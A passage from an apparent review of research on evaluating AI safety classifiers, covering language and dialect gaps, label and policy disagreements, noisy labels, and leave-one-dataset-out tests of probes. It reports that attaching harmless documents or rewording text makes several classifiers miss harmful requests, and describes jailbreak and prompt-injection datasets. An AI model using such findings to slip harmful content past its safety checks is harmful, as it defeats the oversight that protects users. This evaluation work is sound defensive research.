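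The researchers measured AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall instead of at one threshold. In all three parts, average scores for prompts were 5 to 6 points lower in the local languages than in English. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest.

The subject made a much bigger difference than the language in some cases. These are Llama Guard 4's scores:

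| Type of prompt | English | Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| General prompts from English datasets | 92.6 | 84.6 |
| Native speakers' prompts on local topics | 94.6 | 84.7 |
| Requests for locally unacceptable content | 46.0 | 32.4 |

The second row shows that local topics alone caused no problem in English. The classifier struggled when it had to know what people in a country consider unacceptable. Part of the drop may be statistical, because AUPRC tends to be lower when fewer items are harmful. Annotators often disagreed in this part of the benchmark. People in Thailand, for example, disagree about whether criticism of the royal family is acceptable. The researchers counted prompts without a clear majority as safe.

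Another way to include local rules is to build a benchmark from the law, as *BabelSafe* (2026) does with regional AI regulations in their original languages. The language of the policy may also affect a classifier's scores. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes tests of classifiers on answers to questions from refugees and asylum seekers. The classifiers scored answers differently depending on whether the same policy was in English or Farsi. They also approved claims they could not check, such as that an aid organisation exists. More training examples would not fix that, because the text does not contain the information needed to check the claims.

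### Social groups and dialects

A dataset with plenty of English can still misrepresent how people write about, or within, a particular group. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) audited four commercial moderation services: OpenAI's Moderation API, Perspective, Google's text moderation service and Clarifai. The audit used online comments labelled by the group mentioned, along with 1,147 comments from left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit forums.

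Their main measure was demographic parity, the difference between the shares of comments flagged for two groups:

gap = | P(flag | minority group) − P(flag | majority group) |

For OpenAI's service, the gap was 13.2 percentage points for sexual orientation, 7.4 for gender, 5.1 for ethnicity and 3.3 for disability. These are absolute values, so they don't show which group's comments the service flagged more often.

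Flag rates can differ between groups even when error rates don't. If comments mentioning gay people contain more abuse, an accurate classifier should flag more of them. Achara and Chhabra partly addressed this with a second comparison limited to comments that another model rated as negative towards the group. But a service that flagged every comment would have no gap, and Google's service, which had the smallest gaps, also flagged the most comments. Raising the flagging threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 narrowed Perspective's gaps and widened Google's.

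The audit also tested sensitivity to style. When GPT-3.5 reworded the comments, the results from OpenAI's service changed by 20 to 32 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Translating a sentence into German and back changed them by only 5 or 6 points. The service classified many reworded insults as safe. Some of these classifications were correct, since a manual check of 300 harmful comments showed that rewording had made 35 of them harmless.

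In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial services and found that all of them missed too much implicit hate speech, which uses stereotypes or coded language in place of slurs. The services also wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that challenged hate speech. They often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate. Such a word is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with harm. Abusive comments often name the groups they target, so a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of hate. Adding harmless comments that mention the same groups might correct this, but adding more examples of abuse would not.

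There is less good evidence on dialect. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate speech labels than features of white-aligned English. A fair test requires pairs of texts that differ only in dialect, which are hard to make. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) criticises a dataset in which crowdworkers rewrote tweets from African American English into standard English. The instructions also let them change vocabulary and formality, so a classifier might treat the two versions differently for reasons unrelated to dialect. Achara and Chhabra's audit does not provide evidence on dialect, because its group labels describe only a comment's subject or politics.

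### Prompts with documents attached

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. A classifier may then receive a short request followed by several pages of reference text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tests how the added documents affect three versions of Llama Guard and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which were prompted to act as classifiers.

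One study took 6,795 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and attached the five most relevant Wikipedia passages to each. The passages were harmless and the requests stayed the same, so a reliable classifier should have given the same verdict with and without them. The verdict changed for 10.9% of requests on average, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst, changing its verdict on 24% of requests. About nine in ten of those changes were new misses, which raised its miss rate by about 19 percentage points.

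Classifiers that checked responses were affected too. Across 54,179 responses from eight language models, attaching the documents changed 8.4% of verdicts on average. The researchers examined 150 of these changes by hand and judged that 64% were for the worse.

A single passage caused much of the effect, and adding up to nine more made only a modest difference, so prompt length is unlikely to be the main cause. Random passages also changed verdicts, although relevant ones usually had a slightly larger effect.

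When the test was repeated with 1,569 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, about 14% of the verdicts changed. Only a third of those changes were new false positives, and false positives fell overall. The encyclopedia text therefore seems to make everything look safer, which has much the same effect as raising the classifier's threshold. If the classifier provides a score, an operator could partly compensate by lowering the threshold for prompts with documents, but that wouldn't correct the new false positives.

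Two simple remedies had little effect. Having the larger gpt-oss model reason more reduced the share of changed verdicts by about half a percentage point on requests and 1.5 points on responses. Telling the classifiers to ignore the documents reduced changes in several cases, but for four of the five classifiers a larger share of the remaining changes on requests were for the worse.

Longer input sometimes helps classifiers. Kang and colleagues found that most classifiers did better on conversations than on single statements or requests in both code generation and cybersecurity. Their conversations reveal the user's intent over several turns, which gives the classifier more evidence of harm, whereas a Wikipedia article adds harmless text. Performance on one kind of long input is therefore weak evidence of performance on another.

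### Seven benchmarks on one protocol

It is difficult to compare these results because the studies used different tests, measures and classifiers. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, put seven existing benchmarks into one format. Each contributes 198 to 200 English items, about half of them harmful, and the system must either flag an item or pass it:

| Benchmark | What the system judges |
|---|---|
| BeaverTails | A prompt and response, across 14 kinds of harm |
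| XSTest | Prompts that look alarming, both safe and unsafe |
| Ethics | Descriptions of moral or immoral actions |
| WildGuard | Prompts, including jailbreaks |
| Aegis | Prompts and conversations, with detailed harm categories |
| ToxiChat | Offensive remarks in dialogue |
| ToxiGen | Statements about social groups, often without slurs |

ToxiChat comes from Reddit and is a different dataset from ToxicChat. To check the converted labels, Hu had two recent language models relabel 150 items from the six benchmarks other than ToxiGen. The models agreed closely with the labels (kappa of 0.89 and 0.87), but less so on Aegis (0.68 and 0.61).

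Hu tested six general-purpose language models, three more for reference, and four dedicated guardrail classifiers. The general-purpose models made very different kinds of mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. OLMo's average miss rate combines very different results across datasets, including 94% of the harmful items in BeaverTails and 16% of those in XSTest.

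These tendencies were stable across repeated runs and when Hu left out any one benchmark, but they depended heavily on the prompt. The models answered "A" to flag an item and "B" to pass it. When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false-positive rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. On Ethics, OLMo went from missing 80% of harmful items to missing 2%, while its false-positive rate rose from 3% to 73%. The extreme figures for Llama and OLMo therefore partly reflect a bias toward one letter, and shouldn't be taken as fixed properties of the models.

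Human review helped some models more than others. If people handled the half of the items on which Gemma-2-9B was least confident, its error rate fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the rest. OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because it was often confident when it was wrong.

The dedicated classifiers used their own normal output formats, so the letter swap did not apply to them. Hu left Ethics out of this comparison and averaged their results over the other six benchmarks:

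| System | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis (7B) | 18.7% | 16.7% |

Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Aegis all had fewer false positives than the general-purpose average, but Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed far more harmful items. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlap with the benchmarks of the same name.

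Hu concludes that dedicated classifiers can miss more harmful content outside their documented coverage. The best evidence is that ShieldGemma, whose policy covers four types of harm, missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails. But the averages in the table combine harms inside and outside each policy, so they don't show how much of the miss rate comes from gaps in coverage. Some of it may come from a high threshold. Tasawong and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 86.0 for ShieldGemma 9B on general English prompts, which means it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones fairly well, and a lower threshold might catch more of the harmful ones.

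Which classifier is best depends on the costs of the two errors. Hu uses this formula:

cost = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is prevalence, the share of inputs that are harmful, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false positive. If prevalence is 5% and the two errors are equally bad, ShieldGemma has the lowest weighted error of the four classifiers, at 0.061, against 0.130 for WildGuard. If a miss is ten times worse at the same prevalence, WildGuard has the lowest weighted error, at 0.179, and ShieldGemma the highest, at 0.287. These figures assume that the error rates on Hu's benchmarks also apply in deployment, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

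### Harms the policy never covered

Developers can reasonably object that it should not count as an error when a classifier passes content its policy allows. Hu accepted this for Ethics, because these classifiers are not meant to judge whether everyday actions are moral. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual classifier, makes a similar argument about an English benchmark. It says the benchmark labels as harmful many prompts that are safe under the classifier's own policy, which makes the classifier's miss rate look too high.

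The objection is strongest when the classifier's documentation states its coverage clearly and the deployment's policy allows the content that the benchmark counts as missed, because the operator did not want that content flagged. But someone other than the developer should check the disputed labels, including those on items scored as correct. Rechecking only the apparent misses can only lower the error count, because it cannot find errors among the items scored as correct.

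If a classifier misses harmful content outside its policy, the developer may not be to blame, but an operator who needs to block that content still has a problem. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the harms in its policy and 10% of those outside it, and 30% of the harmful inputs in deployment fall outside. Recall in deployment is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The developer can fairly report 90% recall on the harms in the policy, but the operator should plan for 66% and find another way to catch the rest. If the classifier takes its policy as input, the operator can add the missing rules, and any further misses on those harms then count against the classifier.

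The objection explains some of the failures above much better than others. It probably applies to many of the rules in GuardSet-X, since a classifier for general chatbots may have no policy on insider trading or biased code. It also applies to some of the Southeast Asian results, because Tasawong and colleagues told annotators to consider whether content was culturally appropriate in each country, a rule they had added themselves.

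The limits of a classifier's policy do not explain the retrieval failures. Llama Guard 4 correctly flagged many requests, then passed the same requests under the same policy when a Wikipedia article was attached. Policy limits also do not explain why a classifier catches a request in English but misses a faithful translation, unless its documentation excludes that language. An operator therefore cannot judge a classifier's coverage from a list of the harms in its policy alone. The documentation also needs to state the languages and formats in which the developer tested each harm.

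## Labels and safety policies that disagree

A classifier is marked wrong whenever its verdict differs from the test label. But the label may be a mistake, a judgement on which careful people differ, or a correct application of a policy that the operator doesn't use. Better annotation can fix mistaken labels, but it can't determine what the policy should be.

### Three causes of a "wrong" label

An annotator error is a label that the same annotator would change on a second look. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a question about stopping a program, but an annotator working quickly might mark it as a request for violence. Software that labels text by keyword makes the same mistake.

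Annotators can disagree about a borderline case even after reading the rules carefully. Under a rule against insults, some people would label "your cooking could end a friendship" a joke and others would label it rude. A dataset that stores only the majority label omits this disagreement, and a classifier that gives the minority label is marked wrong. Storing every annotator's vote would let researchers score such items separately.

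A label can also be right under one policy and wrong under another. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a healthcare company that wants to allow general wellness explanations but block diagnoses. Tips for sleeping better are allowed under its policy but violate one that forbids all medical advice. Platforms also differ in strictness. X permits consensual adult content if it is properly labelled, while some Reddit communities require posts suitable for a general audience (*FlexGuard*; Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026).

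Conflicts between labels and policies seem to be common. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compares the labels in public benchmarks with the 14-category policy of a classifier developed by Reflection, an AI company. Two language models applied the policy to 5,582 requests from four benchmarks. On 16% of the requests, both models disagreed with the label, and the researchers removed those requests. The conflicts affected 31% of the requests labelled harmful but only 3% of those labelled safe.

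The removals raised scores a great deal. The F1 of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, which had Reflection's policy in its prompt, rose from 73.2 to 85.7 on WildGuardTest and from 71.6 to 88.4 on Aegis 2.0. These gains probably overstate the effect of policy conflicts, because the two judges were also among the models compared, and the filter would remove a correctly labelled item if both judges got it wrong. The filter also can't distinguish annotator errors from policy differences.

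### A benchmark whose labels depend on a cut-off

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 classifiers on 79,331 samples covering eight kinds of harm, including violence, harassment and threats. The samples come from four datasets:

| Dataset | Labelled harmful | Labelled safe | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | 35,938 | Machine toxicity score above or below 0.5 |
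| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 0 | Human annotators |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 0 | All counted as harmful |
| HarmBench | 103 | 0 | All counted as harmful |

Every safe sample comes from RealToxicityPrompts, so the false-positive rates depend entirely on that dataset's labels. It also supplies 73% of the harmful samples.

RealToxicityPrompts contains sentences from the web, each split into an opening and a continuation. Perspective, a moderation service, scored both parts for several kinds of toxicity. Harsh and colleagues averaged the two scores for each kind, took the highest of seven averages, and labelled the sample harmful if it was above 0.5. But they evaluated the classifiers only on the openings. If an opening scores 0.2 for one kind of toxicity and its continuation scores 0.9, the average is 0.55 and the sample is labelled harmful. A classifier that correctly passes the harmless opening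 is then counted as having missed a harmful sample.

The researchers also tried other cut-offs. The table shows how the share of harmful samples changed, along with the F1 scores of three classifiers:

| Cut-off | Samples labelled harmful | Qwen Guard (4B) | Granite Guardian (8B) | ShieldGemma (2B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | 81.9 | 69.2 | 49.5 |
| 0.4 | 79.3% | 82.2 | 72.7 | 52.8 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 75.6 | 72.6 | 58.6 |
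| 0.6 | 32.0% | 58.2 | 61.6 | 56.5 |
| 0.7 | 24.4% | 49.4 | 55.3 | 54.5 |

The labels are sensitive to the cut-off because most of the scores are close to the middle. Moving the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the label of 37,513 samples, or 47% of the benchmark. A large part of the benchmark therefore consists of borderline cases that a machine score has sorted into two groups.

The ranking of classifiers by F1 changes with the cut-off. Qwen Guard falls from first at 0.3 to tenth at 0.7, while ShieldGemma rises from eleventh to third. Harsh and colleagues conclude that the rankings are stable, and the same three classifiers do lead at every cut-off when ranked by recall. But recall alone is a poor basis for ranking, since a classifier that flagged everything would come first. At the 0.5 cut-off, that classifier would also have an F1 of 70.7, which only six of the 14 classifiers exceed.

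One reason given for the 0.5 cut-off is that F1 peaks there, but the full results show a peak at 0.5 for only three of the 14 classifiers, and at 0.4 for eight. In any case, a peak would show only which labels the classifiers agree with most, not whether those labels are right.

How the labels from Qwen Guard, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, are counted matters just as much. The model can label a text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". Counting "controversial" as unsafe raises its recall from 46.75% to 83.97% and moves it from tenth place to first, although its answers are the same. Its precision drops from 89% to 69%, and its false-positive rate, calculated from these figures, rises from 7% to 46%.

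Harsh and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that missing harmful content is worse than blocking harmless content. That may be right for some products, but it is a policy decision, and it largely determines which classifier ranks first. Qwen Guard's first place is also weak evidence that it catches direct requests for harm. It caught only 55% of the prompts in StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, while five other classifiers caught all of them. StrongREJECT has only 154 prompts, so it barely affects the overall score.

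### What a 75% miss rate means for gpt-oss-safeguard

The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model came second to last in the benchmark, missing 75% of the harmful samples. Harsh and colleagues call such behaviour "dangerously conservative". But this model applies whatever policy the operator gives it, so the miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing the policy.

According to the paper's appendix, the model received "NIST category-specific policy prompts". The researchers used the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, to select their samples, but defined the eight kinds of harm themselves. They don't print the prompts or explain which category's rules the model received for a safe sample. The labels on RealToxicityPrompts didn't come from those prompts. If a swear word pushed a sentence's toxicity score above 0.5 but the profanity policy covered only severe abuse, the model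 would be following its instructions by passing the sentence, but the benchmark would count this as a miss.

The model's recall was 83% on StrongREJECT and 81% on HarmBench, where the harm is usually obvious, but only 36% on BeaverTails and 20% on RealToxicityPrompts. About 77% of its misses came from RealToxicityPrompts.

The labels are less likely to explain the BeaverTails result, because people assigned them. BeaverTails annotators judged questions together with answers, so some of the questions may be harmless by themselves. But most of the other classifiers based on language models caught between 82% and 95% of the same questions. The policy prompts may have been too narrow, or the model may have applied them badly. Publishing the policy prompts would let other researchers check these explanations.

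The model looks better in tests with other policies. When Ovalle and colleagues gave it Reflection's policy on their own benchmark, it had an F1 of 76.5 on requests and flagged 4.8% of the safe ones, which implies that it missed about 35% of the unsafe ones. OpenAI reports an F1 of 79.9 on ToxicChat, using a short policy adapted from its internal ones. Suleymanov and colleagues measured an F1 of only 32 on a sample of 270 ToxicChat items, but their evaluation was designed for model responses, so the policy was not the only difference.

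Together, these results suggest that the model is somewhat biased against flagging content, though much less than the 75% figure implies. An operator would need to test it with the policy it will apply and the kind of content it will classify.

The amount of detail in a policy can also change the results. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models that read text and images on posts from the social network Bluesky. The models flagged too many posts when they received only sparse descriptions of the labels. Detailed rules with reasons brought their decisions closer to those of human annotators. The annotators also rated as safe some of the posts that Bluesky had moderated, so even a platform's own decisions may not provide reliable labels.

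### Tests of whether a model follows its policy

OpenAI's internal test gave each model several policies at once and asked it to classify each text under all of them. OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label for every policy. By this strict standard, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on each of five policies, and its errors are independent. The probability that it gets all five right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In general, with accuracy a on each of k policies:

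multi-policy accuracy = aᵏ

Under the same assumption, a score of 46.3% would correspond to an accuracy of about 86% per policy with five policies and 93% with ten. OpenAI does not give the number of policies. Errors also tend to fall on the same difficult texts, which would make the accuracy per policy lower than these estimates.

A single false positive under one policy makes the whole answer wrong, as a miss does, so the remaining 53.7% is not a miss rate and can't confirm or contradict the 75% from the 14-model benchmark. The score is mainly useful for comparing models on the same test. GPT-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 43.2%. The ordinary gpt-oss model on which the larger safeguard model is based scored 32.5%, so the extra training evidently helped.

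*AdaGuard* (2026) scored its 8-billion-parameter model both leniently and strictly on policies with 51 to 100 rules. The model decided correctly whether a text broke the policy in 88.4% of cases, and identified exactly which rules the text broke in 77.2%.

Neither score shows whether a model applies the policy or relies on its own idea of harm, because the two often lead to the same verdict. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this more directly for images. It pairs each image with two policies that require opposite verdicts and measures how often a model gets both right. A model that ignored the policy would give the same verdict both times, so it would get half of the verdicts right but none of the pairs.

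Ding and colleagues ran a related test on text. They sorted 4,000 prompts and responses into five levels of severity, then used three policies to divide them into safe and unsafe. Under the strict policy, only benign items are safe, while the loose policy also allows items of low and moderate severity. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one, even though the researchers chose a new threshold for each policy.

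Part of this fall occurs because fewer items count as harmful under the loose policy. Benign items make up half of the benchmark and the other four severity levels an eighth each, so the harmful share drops from 50% under the strict policy to 25% under the loose one. That change alone would lower the F1 of a classifier with a constant recall of 80% and false-positive rate of 10% from 84 to 76. The rest of the fall suggests that the model's score doesn't rank items by severity very well. If it did, moving the threshold would be enough to adapt the model to a looser policy.

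### Random flips and systematic errors

A developer might hope that a classifier can learn to ignore bad labels. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested this with LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters. Na trained it on a public set of 127,465 examples and flipped a share of the training labels at random, in both directions. T5, a smaller model that writes its verdict as text, went through the same test. These are the average F1 scores on public benchmarks:

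| Training labels flipped | LeanGuard | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost about 0.81 points for every 10% of labels flipped, and T5 lost about 1.55. The LeanGuard figures come from a single training seed, but the losses are larger than the usual variation between seeds, and the trend is nearly linear. The flips added to any errors already in the data, so the 0% row doesn't represent perfect labels.

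A short calculation shows why random flips do so little damage. Let p be the probability that an input of a certain kind is harmful, and η the share of labels flipped. The probability that the training data label such an input harmful is:

p′ = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

If every label has the same chance of being flipped, and that chance is below 50%, the flips don't change which label is more likely for an input. With 30% of labels flipped, an input that is 90% likely to be harmful is still labeled harmful 66% of the time. The flips make the pattern harder to learn, but given enough examples, a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would reach the same verdicts as it would without them.

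Errors in one direction do change which inputs the classifier flags. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 30% of harmless items as harmful and make no mistakes on harmful ones. Then p′ = p + 0.3(1 − p), which exceeds 0.5 when p exceeds about 0.29. The classifier would learn to flag many inputs that are probably harmless.

Actual label disputes seem much closer to this second pattern. In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to relabel 48,218 texts from public and private datasets for a commercial classifier. The model changed 20.9% of the labels, and 97% of those changes were from violation to acceptable. The researchers attribute many of the original labels to keyword tagging. They checked only samples of the changes, so some may be the model's mistakes. Still, Ovalle and colleagues found a similar imbalance: 89% of the requests they removed were labelled harmful.

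The worst case is an error that covers a whole stratum. The music publisher wants to block requests for full song lyrics, but a dataset might label all such requests harmless, so that p′ = 0 for them. If these requests make up 2% of the training data, only 2% of the labels are wrong, far fewer than in Na's mildest test, but the classifier would still learn to pass nearly all of the requests.

Such an error can also go unnoticed. Na flipped only training labels, so the test could reveal the damage. When training and test labels follow the same mistaken rule, the classifier scores well by repeating the mistake. Na's experiment is good evidence that occasional careless labels need not ruin a classifier, but it doesn't cover mistakes that annotators or labelling software make consistently.

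### Relabelling by vote and human review

Developers who combine several datasets need one policy for all of them, but having people relabel everything is expensive. Developers commonly compromise by having language models vote and sending only the disputed items to people. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* to build GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations from nine datasets.

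The researchers first merged the datasets' harm categories into a single list of 15. Three models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) then labeled each conversation as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, identified the categories it violated. The researchers accepted the labels when all three models agreed on both safety and categories, which happened for 20,133 conversations (62%). Trained annotators labeled the other 12,327 using written definitions and examples, and the researchers checked samples of new annotations every day.

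This approach labels every item under the same policy and has people review only the items on which the models disagree. However, nobody reviews an item on which all three models make the same mistake. Mo and colleagues call GuardZoo human-annotated, but models alone chose most of its labels.

Shared mistakes are more common than the number of models might suggest. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test had 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct. The number of independent votes to which k judges are equivalent is:

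effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Kohli measured 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, three judges would be worth about 1.7.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and about 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. If GuardZoo's unanimous labels had a 9% error rate, about 1,800 would be wrong. This number is only an illustration, because Kohli's task was not about safety and GuardZoo also required agreement on the categories. Some of Kohli's "errors" may also be cases on which people disagreed.

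Models that label safety data seem most likely to make the same mistakes where a rule depends on local knowledge or goes against their usual training. For example, three models might all accept a joke that is offensive only in one country, or all flag blunt medical language that a hospital's policy allows. A classifier trained on these labels would learn the errors because they are systematic.

If the voters who label the training data share mistakes, a classifier can learn those mistakes, and a test set labelled in the same way would count them as correct. After fine-tuning on GuardZoo's training data, Llama Guard 3 8B improved from an F1 of 69.9 to 90.5 on GuardZoo's test data. Much of this gain may come from learning the new policy, which is the purpose of fine-tuning, but the score would also rise if the model had learned the voters' shared mistakes.

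Having people check a random sample of the unanimous labels would help. If they checked 300 of the 20,133 and found no errors, the error rate would be below about 1% with 95% confidence. The sample could still miss errors concentrated in a small group of items, so developers should also check extra items from categories and languages where they expect the models to share a weakness. The reviewers need to know the deployment's policy and the local context, or they may approve the models' mistakes.

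## Why test data from familiar sources overstates performance

Developers often set aside a random part of their collected data for testing and train the classifier on the rest. The test items therefore come from the same datasets as the training items and share their style, format and labelling rules. If the inputs in deployment come from other sources, the test score can greatly overstate how well the classifier performs on them.

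### Recognising the dataset instead of the harm

Suppose a developer combines two datasets. One contains 1,000 harmful requests, all short commands such as "Write a threatening letter to my neighbour". The other contains 1,000 harmless business emails, all beginning with "Subject:". A classifier that flags every text without a subject line gets all 2,000 right. It also gets a perfect score on any random test sample from the combined data, because the same pattern holds there. But if it is given 200 new texts, split evenly between harmful commands, harmless commands, harmful emails and harmless emails, it flags every command and passes every email. Its accuracy is then 50%, the same as guessing.

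The missing subject line is a shortcut, as was the word "black" for the moderation services that treated it as a sign of hate. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes shortcuts more broadly as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in harder conditions, such as real use.

Shortcuts are easy to learn when every item in a dataset has the same label, because anything that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. Mosscap, a public collection of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, contains only malicious prompts. In the version Fomin prepared for the probes described earlier, each prompt began with the same instructions telling the chatbot to keep the password secret. A classifier could catch every attack in Mosscap by recognising those instructions.

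*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes rely on the form of a prompt. Each probe was trained on one malicious and one harmless dataset. GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of the malicious prompts while keeping their grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts, depending on the model and datasets. When GPT-4o reworded cleaned prompts from two of the datasets in a different style, the probes flagged at most 17% of them.

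The same paper reports that a much simpler classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, usually reached over 95% accuracy on familiar data, compared with over 98% for the probes. A high score on this kind of test therefore requires little understanding of harm. But the experiment is an extreme case, because the probes were trained on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, with no examples that could teach them to separate harm from style. Probes trained on a larger and more varied collection might do better.

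### How to leave one dataset out

In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, researchers shuffle all their data, divide it into five parts, and test each part on a classifier trained on the other four. Nearly every dataset then appears in both training and testing. A leave-one-dataset-out test divides the data by source:

1. Collect K labelled datasets, and merge any that share a source.
2. Set aside one dataset, Dᵢ.
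3. Train a new classifier on all the others, choosing its settings without using Dᵢ.
4. Score the new classifier on Dᵢ.
5. Repeat until each dataset has been left out once, and report each score separately as well as any overall figure.

As a formula:

scoreᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained without Dᵢ, and M is a measure such as accuracy. Accuracy equals recall if Dᵢ contains only harmful items, and one minus the false-positive rate if it contains only harmless ones. AUC compares harmful items with harmless ones, so it is undefined for a dataset with only one kind. Researchers who want a single AUC can pool the scores from all K classifiers.

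### Results on 18 datasets

Fomin applied this test to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in emails, tool results or other text that a model reads. Fomin merged a small password dataset into Mosscap because the two share the same instructions. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six were entirely malicious, five entirely harmless and six mixed. The main classifiers were logistic regression probes, which convert a weighted sum into a probability.

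With Llama 3.1 8B, cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996, and test sets from the same sources gave 0.997. Leaving out one dataset at a time gave 0.912. An AUC of 0.996 means that the probe ranks a malicious prompt below a harmless one in about 0.4% of pairs, and 0.912 means that it does so in 8.8%, or 22 times as often. The other base models also had large gaps:

| Base model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, one dataset left out | Gap in points |
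|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Cross-validation made the four models look almost identical, although the Qwen probes did much worse on new sources. For most of the models, Fomin chose which layer's activations to use by leave-one-dataset-out accuracy. This favours the leave-one-dataset-out results, so the true gaps between them and the cross-validation results may be slightly larger.

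Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on a familiar source with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy, familiar source | Accuracy, left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
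| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Enron is a collection of ordinary business emails. The probe flagged 0.8% of them when it had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it had not. A company that relied on the lower figure could expect fewer than one false alarm per hundred emails but get about 17 if its emails came from a source missing from the training data.

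The size of the loss is hard to predict from the type of attack. Among datasets of plain harmful requests, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out of training. Among prompt injection datasets, it got 98.9% of InjecAgent right and 63.1% of BIPIA. Changing the base model could reverse a result, since the probe on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

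The results also depended on which token's activations the probe read. It caught 42.8% of HarmBench when it read the last token of the user's message, and 65% when it read the last token before the model's reply. But that switch also cut its recall on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, from 71% to 29%. The 42.8% figure therefore reflects one probe design and doesn't show that HarmBench requests are inherently hard to detect.

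### Evidence on what the probes learned

To find out whether the probes could have recognised the datasets, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 14% for always naming the largest dataset. Torralba and Efros introduced this kind of test in image recognition in 2011. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that modern networks identified which of three large image collections a picture came from with 84.7% accuracy.

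A high score on this test shows that shortcuts are available, but it doesn't show that a safety classifier uses them. Datasets can differ for legitimate reasons. For example, attempts to steal a password are easy to tell apart from requests for weapons because the harms are different.

Fomin therefore also measured how much the probe's weights depended on individual datasets. For this, a sparse autoencoder converted the activations into a long list of features, each of which ideally represents one concept. The probe gives each feature j a weight wⱼ. Fomin retrained the probe without each dataset in turn and calculated the feature's retention:

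rⱼ = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (wⱼ without dataset i) / (wⱼ with all datasets)

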